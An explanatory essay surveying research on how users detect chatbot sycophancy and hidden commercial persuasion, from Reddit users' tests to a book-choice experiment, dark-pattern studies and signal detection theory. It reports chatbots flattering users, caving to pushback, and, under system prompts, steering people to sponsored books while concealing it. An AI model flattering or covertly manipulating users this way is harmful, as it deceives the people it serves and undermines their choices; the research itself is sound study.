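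Some users then test the model with deliberate errors. The founder of a start-up submitted business ideas with deliberate flaws and reported that ChatGPT supported them all. This works because the tester already knows the right answer. The test can still mislead, since the model may have overlooked the flaw. To check whether the model could find it, a user can present the same plan as a stranger's and ask what is wrong with it.

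Another user posed as two people. They first showed ChatGPT an angry message berating someone over a misunderstanding, and it replied that the writer had lashed out. The user then claimed to be the writer and insisted they had been calm and tactical. ChatGPT replied that it wished others were as collected and sharp. The user's defence might have justified some change of opinion, but the angry message had not changed, and it is hard to see what else could have justified praising the writer's composure.

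Users can test a chatbot for sycophancy by contradicting it and seeing whether it gives in. One user noticed that ChatGPT told them they were correct whenever they pushed back, though they knew they were not always right. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which follow-ups as slight as "Are you sure?" made models change their answers 46% of the time. A changed answer is not always sycophantic, because the first answer may have been wrong, so the test is more informative when the user objects to something they know is right.

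Other users gave the same prompt to several chatbots, or to older and newer versions of ChatGPT. One reported that a competitor rejected a proposal outright while ChatGPT approved it without reservation. The competitor's reply gave the user something to compare ChatGPT's with, as the neutral reply did in Shi and colleagues' study. However, the comparison shows only that the two products differ. The competitor might be unusually harsh, or both might be wrong.

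Finally, users reworded a question to see whether the answer changed with the wording. After several attempts, one concluded that any hint of the answer they wanted would push ChatGPT towards it. This test needs less expert knowledge than the others, and it can be made much more rigorous.

### A reframing test from start to finish

A user may suspect that a chatbot sides with whoever is typing. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots for this, using disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a 15-year-old asks whether they were wrong to get angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In a second version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. The chatbot had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault", and it found neither the teenager nor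 the mother at fault.

Klem and Peters count such a pair as sycophantic because they think nobody can consistently favour both sides. I am not so sure in this case, since a mother may be entitled to an evening out and her child entitled to be annoyed about dinner.

 The two versions also differ in more than the narrator. The teenager mentions a sports bar, while the mother describes a "much-needed night" with colleagues. A user can avoid both problems as follows:

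1. Write one neutral account of the dispute that includes both people's reasons.
2. Make two copies that differ in a single line, which identifies the user as either the teenager or the mother.
3. End both copies with a question that cannot clear everyone, such as who was more at fault, and request a one-word answer.
4. Decide in advance how many times to run each copy, and alternate between them in case the provider updates the product partway through.
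5. Start a new chat each time, with the memory feature off, and record every answer.

Researchers use a similar test. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 60 disputes, presenting the same position once as "my" opinion and once as "their" opinion. A model that judged only the content would support the position equally in both cases. New chats are necessary because a model's earlier exchanges with a user often make it more sycophantic, as *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports.

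The repetitions are necessary because a model's answers vary by chance. If the dispute is difficult, a model that ignores who is asking might blame the mother in half of all chats and the teenager in the other half. If the user runs each copy once, there is a 25% chance that the model will blame the mother when the teenager asks and the teenager when the mother asks, which would look exactly like flattery. More generally, if the model blames the mother with probability *p* whoever is asking, the chance of this misleading result is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

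A few repetitions make such an accident unlikely. With three chats per copy, the chance that all six answers favour the narrator is at most (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. With five per copy, it is at most (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

Mixed results require more chats. Suppose the model blames the mother in four of the teenager's five chats and in one of the mother's five. Randomly shuffling those ten answers between the two narrators would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 10% of the time. With a split of eight of ten against two of ten, the figure would fall to about 1%.

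A clear result shows that the chatbot's verdict on this dispute depends on who is asking, but not which verdict is right or what caused the difference. It also does not show that the chatbot would behave the same way in other disputes, especially if the user tried several and remembered only the most striking. A consistent verdict does not prove impartiality either, because one person may be so plainly at fault that even a sycophantic model blames them.

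A user's own test has one advantage over most published research in that it examines the product they actually use. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which tested models mainly through the interfaces that companies provide for developers. When they compared those interfaces with the consumer apps, the apps were generally more sycophantic, but DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82.3% of disputes through the developer interface and only 43% through the app. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, but that would not explain such a large difference on the same disputes.

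### What users did about it

Many users on r/ChatGPT tried to correct the behaviour with custom instructions, standing requests saved in the settings. The start-up founder told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, and reported that it now did so gently. Another user found that instructions beginning with "Be" produced a more robotic tone than those beginning with "You are". A third compared ChatGPT to a toddler who hears only the forbidden thing, and recommended telling it how to begin its answers instead of what to avoid. Someone else created a mode in which the model gave only the answer, so that 1+1 produced "2".

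Noshin and colleagues collected these reports but did not test whether the instructions worked. An instruction can remove the compliments without making the model's judgement more independent. A model told to find faults may also find them in good work. The trap with the flawed business idea would reveal only the first problem. To detect the second, the user would also have to submit a sound idea.

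Other users changed their questions. One said that ChatGPT warned them off bananas when they asked whether bananas are an allergen and mentioned feeling unwell after eating one. This user preferred to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general. Some experimental evidence supports neutral wording. A working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by Fortune (2026), found that a chatbot is less likely to be sycophantic if it first converts the user's statement into a question.

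Turning a statement into a question may not be enough, however. Choi and colleagues rewrote 300 requests for relationship advice as statements, conditionals, questions and commands, and added versions of each that presupposed the user was right. Grammatical form alone made no systematic difference to the sycophancy of GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, and what the user implied mattered more. The finding is tentative because their automated judges often disagreed with human raters about whether a model had accepted the user's premises. But it fits the banana example, in which the first version was already a question and still revealed the answer the user expected. Neutral wording may also leave out a symptom the chatbot ought to know about.

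Some people learned to skim past the praise. One said their eyes now jumped to where the content started. Others switched products, including the start-up founder, who moved to Grok after it called an offensive joke rude. A few stopped using chatbots for anything personal and kept them for practical tasks. Skimming is the easiest response, but it doesn't help when the advice itself is sycophantic.

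Some users valued the AI's validation during a mental health crisis or after an abusive relationship, and one who identified as a mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o's encouragement as healing. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% expressed negative feelings. They estimate that 7.97% discussed custom instructions and 1.29% discussed problems of trust.

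These percentages come from counting keywords and are too rough to show whether praise or complaint was more common. Noshin and colleagues found the posts with 73 search terms taken from academic papers, including words as loose as "letter", "press" and "somewhat", which must have brought in many unrelated discussions. They then estimated the feelings in the posts with a dictionary that links words to emotions, which can easily give the wrong result for sarcastic posts.

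Users also tried to explain what they had noticed. Many considered sycophancy a business decision to keep people engaged, and one pointed to an instruction in GPT-4o's system prompt to match the user's "vibe". Others called it a side effect of training on human ratings, though this explanation appeared in only about 0.05% of the discussions, according to the keyword count. A few blamed users, either for feeding the model contradictory ideas or for rewarding flattery. One claimed that their own taste for affirmation was making ChatGPT more sycophantic towards everyone else.

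## How much users miss when they are not looking

The Reddit users who set traps for ChatGPT were already suspicious of it, and a moderator asked Shi and colleagues' participants whether each reply was manipulative. Most people who open a chatbot are focused on a task, such as fixing code or choosing a book. To find out how many of them notice designed behaviour, researchers have to let them finish the task before asking about the chatbot.

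*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books.

### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

Participants picked one e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles drawn from readers' lists of the best books since 2010. They expected to receive the book. (Logistical problems later led the researchers to pay them its price in cash instead, but nobody knew this during the study.) Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

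The software secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. It chose them at random, so they suited participants no better than the rest, and people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The study had five arms of 400 to 404 people each:

- **Search:** sponsored books appeared at the top of each page of results.
- **Placement only:** the chatbot showed five books at a time with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
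- **Persuasion:** the system prompt told the model to push people strongly towards sponsored books and never to reveal this.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the model pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the system prompt also told the model to avoid raising suspicion, for instance by keeping its descriptions similar in length.

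| Arm | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy among those who noticed | Detection accuracy overall | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
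| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled that share, and the five models did not differ reliably from one another.

Salvi and colleagues had three language models code the conversations for persuasive tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. In the persuasion arm, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others. They were also much more likely to link sponsored books to tastes the participant had mentioned. They described the other books more flatly and with more caveats.

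People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the competing books or described them in a perfunctory way. Praise showed no clear link with their choices, probably because nearly every sponsored book received it. The models adapted their tactics to each conversation, so these links don't prove that the caveats changed anyone's mind. But they suggest that a user who watches for exaggerated praise of one book may miss how the chatbot plays down the others.

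### Most people noticed nothing

After choosing a book, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw every book from their session and marked the ones they thought the system had favoured. Their detection accuracy was the share of marked books that were sponsored, and anyone who answered no scored zero.

The average score in the persuasion arm was 17.9%. A score that low could mean that people sensed a bias but blamed the wrong books, or that they sensed nothing. The two halves of the question show that it was mostly the second. Only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but the books they marked were sponsored 80.1% of the time, against 20% for random guesses. Multiplying the two figures gives the overall score:

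0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

The average was therefore about 82 points below a perfect score. People who noticed nothing accounted for about 78 of those points, and people who noticed a bias but marked the wrong books accounted for only about 4.

The promotion had evidently left signs that a suspicious reader could detect. But those who noticed may have had the conversations where it was most blatant, so the others might not have found the right book even if they had looked.

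When the model concealed its intent, 14.6% of people reported bias, which is statistically indistinguishable from the rates in the search and placement-only conditions. Concealment also reduced the benefit to the imaginary sponsor. Ordinary persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices 34 points above placement only, while concealed persuasion raised it by 14 points, about 60% less. A company that feared being caught might still accept that reduction.

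### What the label and the debriefing changed

With the warning and the labels, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the margin of error ranged from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so a useful effect is still possible.

More oddly, only 39.9% of people in this arm reported noticing any bias. The other 60% had read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and had then seen those books labelled. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took in the label without connecting it to the way the chatbot described the books.

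The wording of the question may also be responsible. Shoppers are used to sponsored products and may not think of an openly labelled one as "bias". If so, some people in the unlabelled arms may also have noticed a sales pitch, considered it normal and answered no. The 22.3% figure would then underestimate how many people noticed the promotion, though it would still be a fair estimate of how many objected to it enough to call it bias.

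The last column of the table comes from a test of how much people valued their choice. Participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. In the persuasion arm 37.6% kept the book, and this share did not differ significantly between arms. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion arms. Salvi and colleagues attribute the fall to reactance, or resistance to a perceived attempt to limit one's freedom of choice.

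The change was only five points partly because most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. About 152 people in the persuasion arm had kept their book. After the debriefing, 26 of them, roughly one in six, switched to the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to the book.

The debriefing itself may have caused part of this, because hearing that an experiment was about manipulation may put people off a book whatever the chatbot said about it. The share who kept the book fell by 3.2 points even with the placement-only chatbot, which had used neutral descriptions. It fell as much in the labelled arm as in any other, although people there had known about the sponsorship all along.

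Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. Nearly every book in the catalogue was popular, so steering them towards one title instead of another did them little harm. Salvi and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to electronics or financial products, where a bad recommendation costs more.

### Separating detection from suspicion

A high detection rate does not always mean that people are good at detecting promotion. Someone who calls every chatbot biased will catch every biased one, without being able to tell it from an honest one. Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory, which requires two measurements:

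- The **hit rate**, *H*, is how often people report promotion when there is some.
- The **false-alarm rate**, *F*, is how often they report promotion when there is none.

The theory assumes that every conversation leaves the user with some degree of suspicion. Honest conversations produce varying amounts of it, spread in a bell curve around a low average. Promotional conversations produce a second bell curve around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"), and it represents the user's ability to tell the two kinds of conversation apart:

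*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A user whose hit rate equals their false-alarm rate has a *d′* of zero, however many promotions they catch.

Users also need a threshold, called the criterion, above which they report their suspicion. One common formula for it is

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

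A positive value means that the user is reluctant to report promotion, and a negative value means that they report it readily.

The hit rate in Salvi and colleagues' persuasion arm was 22.3%. Suppose that 10% of people would also have reported bias after talking to a chatbot that promoted nothing. Then:

- *z*(22.3%) ≈ −0.76 and *z*(10%) ≈ −1.28
- *d′* ≈ −0.76 + 1.28 = 0.52
- *c* ≈ −½ × (−0.76 − 1.28) = 1.02

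On these figures, users have some ability to detect promotion, but the two bell curves overlap heavily. Users also have a high threshold for suspecting a chatbot. If they lowered it until they suspected half of all honest chatbots, they would catch about 70% of the promotional ones, triple their current hit rate, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

The 10% false-alarm rate is invented, because every arm of the study contained some kind of promotion and so false alarms could not be measured. The result depends heavily on this rate. A rate of 2% would give a *d′* of 1.29, and a rate of 20% would give 0.08, which is hardly better than guessing.

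The placement-only arm is the nearest substitute, because its chatbot described all the books neutrally. Using the 10.7% of people in that arm who reported bias as the false-alarm rate gives a *d′* of 0.48. But the chatbot showed sponsored books first, and some of those people may have noticed. The true false-alarm rate could therefore be lower, and users could be somewhat better at detecting bias than this *d′* suggests.

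The same gap makes the labelled arm hard to interpret. More people reported bias there, perhaps because the labels helped them see it, or perhaps because the warning made them more likely to answer yes. Their 87.3% accuracy in marking books suggests that the labels gave them useful information. To measure the effect of the warning, an experimenter would have to give it to people whose chatbot wasn't promoting anything.

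False alarms matter because a user who distrusts an honest chatbot is as badly calibrated as one who trusts a dishonest one. Suppose one shopping conversation in ten contains hidden promotion. In 1,000 conversations, users with the rates in the example would notice the promotion in 22 of the 100 that contain it and wrongly suspect 90 of the other 900, so about one suspicion in five would be correct. With the lower threshold, they would catch 70 but wrongly suspect 450, and only about one suspicion in seven would be correct.

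### What earlier studies of websites and apps found

People were missing dark patterns in apps well before chatbots began to recommend products. In *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020) surveyed 240 popular apps, then showed examples from them to 589 users in an online experiment. Most users did not recognize the dark patterns.

The researchers called this "DP-blindness" and found they were prone to it themselves. The two who classified the apps reviewed the recordings together, partly because even an expert working alone could overlook a pattern.

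Another kind of experiment measures what people do, regardless of what they notice. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a paid data protection plan. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, although nobody had to pay.

Di Geronimo and colleagues, citing an early version of the study, report that 11% signed up when the offer contained no dark pattern. A mild dark pattern replaced the plain refusal with a button marked "Other options", and 26% signed up. An aggressive one made people who refused read about identity theft and wait ten seconds, and 42% signed up.

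Researchers can estimate the design's influence without asking anyone about it, by comparing sign-ups with those in the group that saw no dark pattern. The mild version led about 15 more people in every 100 to sign up, but the experiment can't identify them, because they look the same as the 11 who would have signed up anyway. The 20% baseline in the book study works in the same way. A participant who chose a sponsored book may have liked it for its own sake, and could not find out whether they would have chosen it without the sales pitch.

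In July 2020, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues asked 406 adults in the UK to look for anything on ten screens that might influence their behaviour (*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, 2021). Nine screens contained dark patterns and one, a plain sign-in page, did not. Each screen disappeared after 10 to 40 seconds, and participants then described what they had noticed and what they thought the company wanted to achieve with it.

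Of these participants, 59% correctly identified the dark patterns on at least five of the nine screens. The average success rate across all nine was about 47%, but it varied widely between screens. Most people (84%) spotted the dark pattern on a hotel page that claimed high demand and few remaining rooms. Only 14% fully identified the problem with a file-sharing site that used one button both to accept its terms and to consent to advertising cookies, though another 36% partly identified it.

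Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues suggest that people have grown used to designs such as forced consent. They also point out that omissions are hard to notice because the user must already know what should be there. The shopping chatbots exploited a similar weakness when they gave sponsored books a full recommendation and the others a sentence that read like a genre label. A reader who notices that a description is short still can't see the more appealing one that the model might have written.

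Participants under 40 found more of the dark patterns than the oldest group, and those with a degree or vocational training found more than those with only a school education. People also tended to think that manipulative design was a bigger danger to others than to themselves. This is understandable, since people can't remember tricks they didn't notice. One participant said that the elements they missed "were obvious when pointed out".

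Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues give no result for the sign-in page, which could have supplied the false-alarm rate that the book study lacks. A later study of social media compared interfaces with and without dark patterns. According to *Level Up or Game Over* (2024), a study of mobile games that summarizes it, users could tell the two apart statistically, but not well enough to avoid harm. Their *d′* was therefore above zero, but too small to protect them.

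### Why interviews produce higher recognition rates

When Shi and colleagues showed 34 people a chatbot that recommended particular Amazon products, 31 noticed the favouritism. In the book study, where the chatbots pushed products much harder, 22.3% of participants in the persuasion arm noticed any bias. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and several features of the studies probably contributed to it.

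When an interviewer asks whether a reply is manipulative, people are more likely to report a vague unease because the question gives them permission to do so. The question also directs their attention. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues, reviewing a study by Di Geronimo and colleagues, note that participants became better at spotting dark patterns once they knew that some might be present.

Shi and colleagues also put a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, and according to signal detection theory, this alone should help a great deal. People who must decide which of two replies is manipulative don't need a threshold, because they can pick whichever seems more suspicious. The theory gives their chance of being right as Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the reverse of *z* and turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. With the *d′* of 0.52 from the example, this comes to about 64%, almost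 three times the 22.3% hit rate that the same ability produced in the live task.

The 64% is close to the 68% of patterns that Shi and colleagues' participants recognized, but only by coincidence, since the 0.52 rests on an invented number and their participants could also answer that neither reply was manipulative. The calculation still shows how two studies could report very different recognition rates for people with the same ability.

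The shoppers could compare descriptions, because the chatbot described five books at a time. But an enthusiastic description of one book could simply mean that it matched the user's request. Salvi and colleagues could rule this out because they knew that the software had picked the sponsored books at random. To rule it out, a shopper would have had to compare the chatbot's descriptions with the catalogue's, or repeat the same request many times and see which books the chatbot favoured.

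The shoppers were also busy choosing a book, much as some of Shi and colleagues' participants were absorbed in the coding bug. In a live task, the recommendation that promotes a product is also the help the user wanted, so it is natural to judge it by whether the book sounds good.

The two studies also differed in ways unrelated to whether participants were looking. Shi and colleagues interviewed young, regular chatbot users about scenarios written to illustrate manipulation. Unrequested shopping links are also easier to notice than a warm description of a novel in a bookshop. A fairer test would ask new participants to look for promotion in the conversations from the book study, and would include some conversations that contained none. The difference between their *d′* and that of the original shoppers would show how much looking helps.

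The live task is the better guide to everyday use, but even there the researchers eventually asked a direct question about bias. Some of the 22.3% may have become suspicious only when they read that question.

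## How users explain what they have noticed

A shopper who notices that a chatbot keeps praising one novel still has to work out why. The chatbot may have matched the book to their taste, or a publisher may have paid for the recommendation. The praise reads the same either way, but the shopper's explanation affects whether they buy the book and what they think of the company that runs the chatbot.

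### How an act becomes a tactic

Consumer psychologists began studying such explanations long before chatbots, mostly with advertisements and salespeople. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, pointed out that researchers had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion, which they called persuasion knowledge. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as people's understanding of common marketing tactics and their assumptions about marketers' goals.

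Suppose a furniture shop has a window sign that reads "Sale ends tonight". A newcomer takes it as information about prices, but someone who sees the same sign every day takes it as a way to hurry customers. Friestad and Wright called this shift the change-of-meaning principle. Once people recognize an act as a tactic, they can try to resist it and may also revise their opinion of whoever performed it. The regular passer-by now trusts the shop less, despite having learned nothing about its furniture.

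In an experiment reported in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) measured how much a suspected motive matters when the words stay the same. Earlier research had found that asking people whether they intend to do something can change what they do, making them do it more if they approve of the activity and less if they disapprove. Williams and colleagues suspected that this works because people don't see a simple question as an attempt to persuade them.

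Researchers asked 232 marketing students how likely they were to floss, or to eat fatty foods, in the coming week. Some students saw only the question. Others also saw a line underneath naming a sponsor, which was either a professional body, such as the American Dental Association, or an invented trade group with something to gain, such as the "Association of Dental Products Manufacturers". Students who answered the flossing question served as the comparison group for fatty foods, and vice versa. A week later, the 205 students who came to class reported what they had done.

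| What students saw | Times they flossed | Times they ate fatty foods |
|---|---|---|
| No question about this behaviour | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| Question without a sponsor | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Question from a professional body | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Question from a trade group | 1.75 | 3.74 |

When a trade group was the one asking, the question about fatty foods no longer had a statistically significant effect, and students asked about flossing reported doing it far less than if nobody had asked. They were reacting to the sponsor's motive, even though flossing was good for them whoever sold the floss. Some may have expressed their annoyance on the form and gone on flossing as usual.

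### When people infer a motive

Most tactics carry no sponsor's name, so people have to infer the motive. In 1995 the marketing researcher Margaret Campbell studied advertisements that lead viewers to infer manipulative intent. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, mention two of the tactics that have this effect: revealing the sponsor late and attracting attention with something unrelated to the product. Viewers who infer manipulative intent tend to like the brand less.

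Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied encounters with salespeople and found that people are more likely to make the inference when an ulterior motive comes easily to mind and when they have attention to spare. Busy customers and uninvolved observers both took an obvious motive into account, but when the motive was less obvious, the busy customers rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did. The people who chose an e-book with Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot were in the same position as the busy customers, which may help explain why so few of them reported any bias.

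People's frame of mind also affects how they judge a claim. Kirmani and Zhu asked 129 students to write about either their hopes or their duties, because earlier research suggested that thinking about duties makes people more cautious. The students then read an advertisement for a fictional camera. In one version, *Consumer Reports* had found that it took better pictures than "the leading brand". The company may have left out the rival's name to hide that the rival was mediocre. Students who had written about duties gave the camera 3.23 out of 7 on average, while those who had written about hopes gave it 4.41.

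The two groups agreed when the advertisement was less ambiguous. Both gave the camera about 4.3 when the same magazine compared it with named rivals, and both gave it low ratings when the evidence came from the company's own study. So caution mattered only when the advertisement could be read as either innocent or suspicious. Many chatbot habits are ambiguous in the same way, so two users can read the same reply and disagree about its purpose.

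Recognizing a tactic can make people more sceptical, but the four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* found that persuasion knowledge can also make a seller more credible. A buyer may know that a money-back guarantee is a sales tactic and still find it reassuring, because a seller of shoddy goods could not easily afford to offer one.

### One sentence, two readings

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for five dinner recipes, and the answer ends with "Would you like me to turn this into a shopping list?"

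The user may read ChatGPT's offer to write a shopping list as courtesy. The list is a natural next step, and the offer saves them from having to think of it and ask. They accept or ignore it, and their opinion of ChatGPT stays the same or improves slightly.

Users may also read the offer as an attempt to keep them in the conversation. Anyone who has used social media can easily think of this explanation, and some companies have made it more plausible. Shi and colleagues cite reports that a conversational search service was testing advertisements as "sponsored follow-up questions". Users who read the offer this way may also reinterpret what came before it, such as the friendly greeting or the compliment on their cooking. Like the students who reported flossing less, they may refuse a shopping list they could have used. They could also accept the list and think less of OpenAI.

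A user may read ChatGPT's closing offer of more help as a courtesy or as an attempt to prolong the conversation. If it is a courtesy, it should appear mainly when there is something useful left to do. The user could test this by asking for several facts that need no follow-up, such as the boiling point of water at sea level. If every answer still ends with an offer, courtesy is a poor explanation. But this would not show that OpenAI wanted to prolong the conversation, because training could have strengthened the habit by accident and spread it to answers where it makes no sense.

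### Facebook users who discovered a filter

ChatGPT users cannot compare an answer with the one a different design would have given. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, gave Facebook users something close to that comparison. An algorithm chose which of their friends' posts appeared in the News Feed. The researchers recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status.

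In a study of 40 Facebook users, researchers first asked each participant whether a public post by an imaginary friend named Sarah would appear in their feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) were sure it would, because they did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. If they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too quickly or visited too rarely. How long participants had been on Facebook made no noticeable difference to whether they knew about the filter. Most of the 15 who knew had noticed that they saw some friends far more than others, and some had reasoned that there was too much material to show it all. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, because Facebook gave them statistics on how many people each post reached.

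The researchers then opened FeedVis, a tool built for the study. One column showed everything a participant's friends had posted over up to a week, and the other showed only what Facebook had displayed. Many of those who had not known about the filter were astonished by how much longer the full column was, and one compared it to waking up in "the Matrix". Across the whole group, 19 people expressed dissatisfaction or anger, especially when the filter had hidden close friends and relatives.

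Some participants who didn't know about the filtering algorithm had already attributed its effects to their friends or the state of a friendship. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and one thought a friend had deactivated her account because of family problems. Another had never seen a particular friend's posts and concluded that they weren't really close. Similarly, chatbot users who don't know that the model praises most questions will probably think that theirs was good.

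Attitudes improved during the session, which lasted up to three hours. More than half the participants came to appreciate the filter once they saw that it mostly hid things like birthday greetings between other people. When participants could rearrange the posts, they moved only 17% on average between "shown" and "hidden". They were less happy with how Facebook ranked their friends, and moved 43% of those friends to a different category.

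Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before the study, and six were less satisfied. One felt "less snubbed" when a post got little response, because they now knew many friends had never seen it. Most had also tried to influence the feed, for example by sorting it by date or being more careful about what they liked. The woman who had misjudged her friendship stopped using Facebook and wrote, "I felt like I was being lied to."

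The study had no control group, and the ten people who did not reply may have been less satisfied than those who did. The recovery also probably depended on FeedVis letting participants see that most of the hidden posts were dull. If they had found that Facebook was hiding their relatives' posts to make room for advertisers, they might have stayed angry. People who learn that a chatbot is biased can rarely inspect what it left out, so they can't reassure themselves in the same way.

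### Folk theories

Participants also began to guess how the filter worked. Researchers call such guesses folk theories. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) defines them as intuitive, informal theories that people develop to explain a technological system's behaviour or consequences, and that guide how they respond to it. Eslami's team described ten folk theories in a second paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016).

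Some of the ten theories were that Facebook favoured friends the participants interacted with, posts that many people had liked, or posts without a photo. Other participants thought the selection was random. In what the researchers called the Eye of Providence theory, Facebook was an all-seeing power that nobody could fully understand.

A folk theory can be wrong and still be useful. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”*, an article on the second paper, gives an example from a 1986 study by Willett Kempton. Some people think a thermostat works like a valve, so that turning it up further makes more heat flow. It actually works more like a switch, turning the heating on and off to maintain a temperature. But people with the valve theory sometimes got better results, including lower energy use.

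A theory matters in practice if it suggests something users can do. When asked how they would change their feeds, participants drew on only two of the ten theories: that Facebook responds to how users interact with friends, and that it responds to their settings. Eight of the 40 participants could not think of any way to change their feeds.

People also form theories about systems they have never used. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ordered by an algorithm. DeVito and colleagues analysed 102,827 tweets posted with #RIPTwitter over the next five days. People protested mostly because they had come to expect and rely on the timeline working in a certain way. Few explained how the new algorithm would work, and most treated "the algorithm" as an outside force that was about to change Twitter. People with more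 specific theories tended to make more specific complaints.

Noshin and colleagues collected Reddit users' explanations of ChatGPT's flattery, which also range from general suspicion of OpenAI's business motives to specific ideas about training. One user thought ChatGPT had learned flattery from human writing and would stop flattering people if society came to value accuracy over agreeableness.

Users try different remedies depending on which theory they hold. Someone who blames the business model may switch to another company, while someone who thinks the model picks up hints about the answer they want will try to ask neutral questions. Someone who believes that flattery simply reflects society has nothing to try. Like the valve theory, the idea about hints can help a user who knows nothing about how training works.

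Users sometimes have evidence for their explanations. The person who blamed GPT-4o's system prompt quoted its instruction to match the user's "vibe". If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI intended the model to adapt its tone to each user. But the stated aim in the same passage is to make the conversation "feel natural", so it doesn't establish that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking longer.

### How much praise should change a user's mind

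Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much a single compliment should count. The figures here are invented for illustration. A user is 80% sure that an assistant is impartial, and thinks there is a 20% chance that its maker designed it to maximize engagement. They believe that impartial assistants include praise in 30% of their replies and engagement-driven ones in 90%. The assistant then praises their question. The probability that it is impartial becomes

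(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%

Now suppose the user believes that impartial assistants praise people in 85% of their replies. The same compliment barely matters:

(0.8 × 0.85) / (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.68 / 0.86 ≈ 79%

The assistant has done the same thing in both cases. Praise is evidence of an engagement motive only to the extent that engagement-driven assistants praise users more often than impartial ones do. If both kinds praise nearly everyone, users can learn almost nothing about which kind they have from a compliment.

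This could explain why many of Shi and colleagues' participants accepted flattery as ordinary chatbot behaviour. They had seen so much of it that it no longer seemed to mean anything. But the 85% must be the rate among *impartial* assistants, and users can easily substitute the rate among the assistants they have tried, which is the only one they know from experience. If every popular chatbot flatters people to keep them engaged, flattery will seem normal even though no impartial assistant would behave that way. Users who assume that common behaviour is innocent will then trust all of these chatbots too much.

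Praise for bad work is more informative than praise in general. Suppose an impartial assistant would praise an obviously flawed business plan 5% of the time, and an assistant designed for engagement would praise it 60% of the time. One such compliment would lower a user's confidence that the assistant is impartial from 80% to 25%. This is why the Reddit users who submitted deliberate mistakes learned more than they could have by counting compliments.

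### Whom to blame

Friestad and Wright's model is about people facing a persuader with goals, such as a salesperson who wants a commission. With a chatbot, it is less clear who the persuader is. The chatbot writes the reply, the company trains the chatbot and earns the money, and the user's wording affects the reply. Shi and colleagues' participants blamed all three, and often thought responsibility was shared or unclear.

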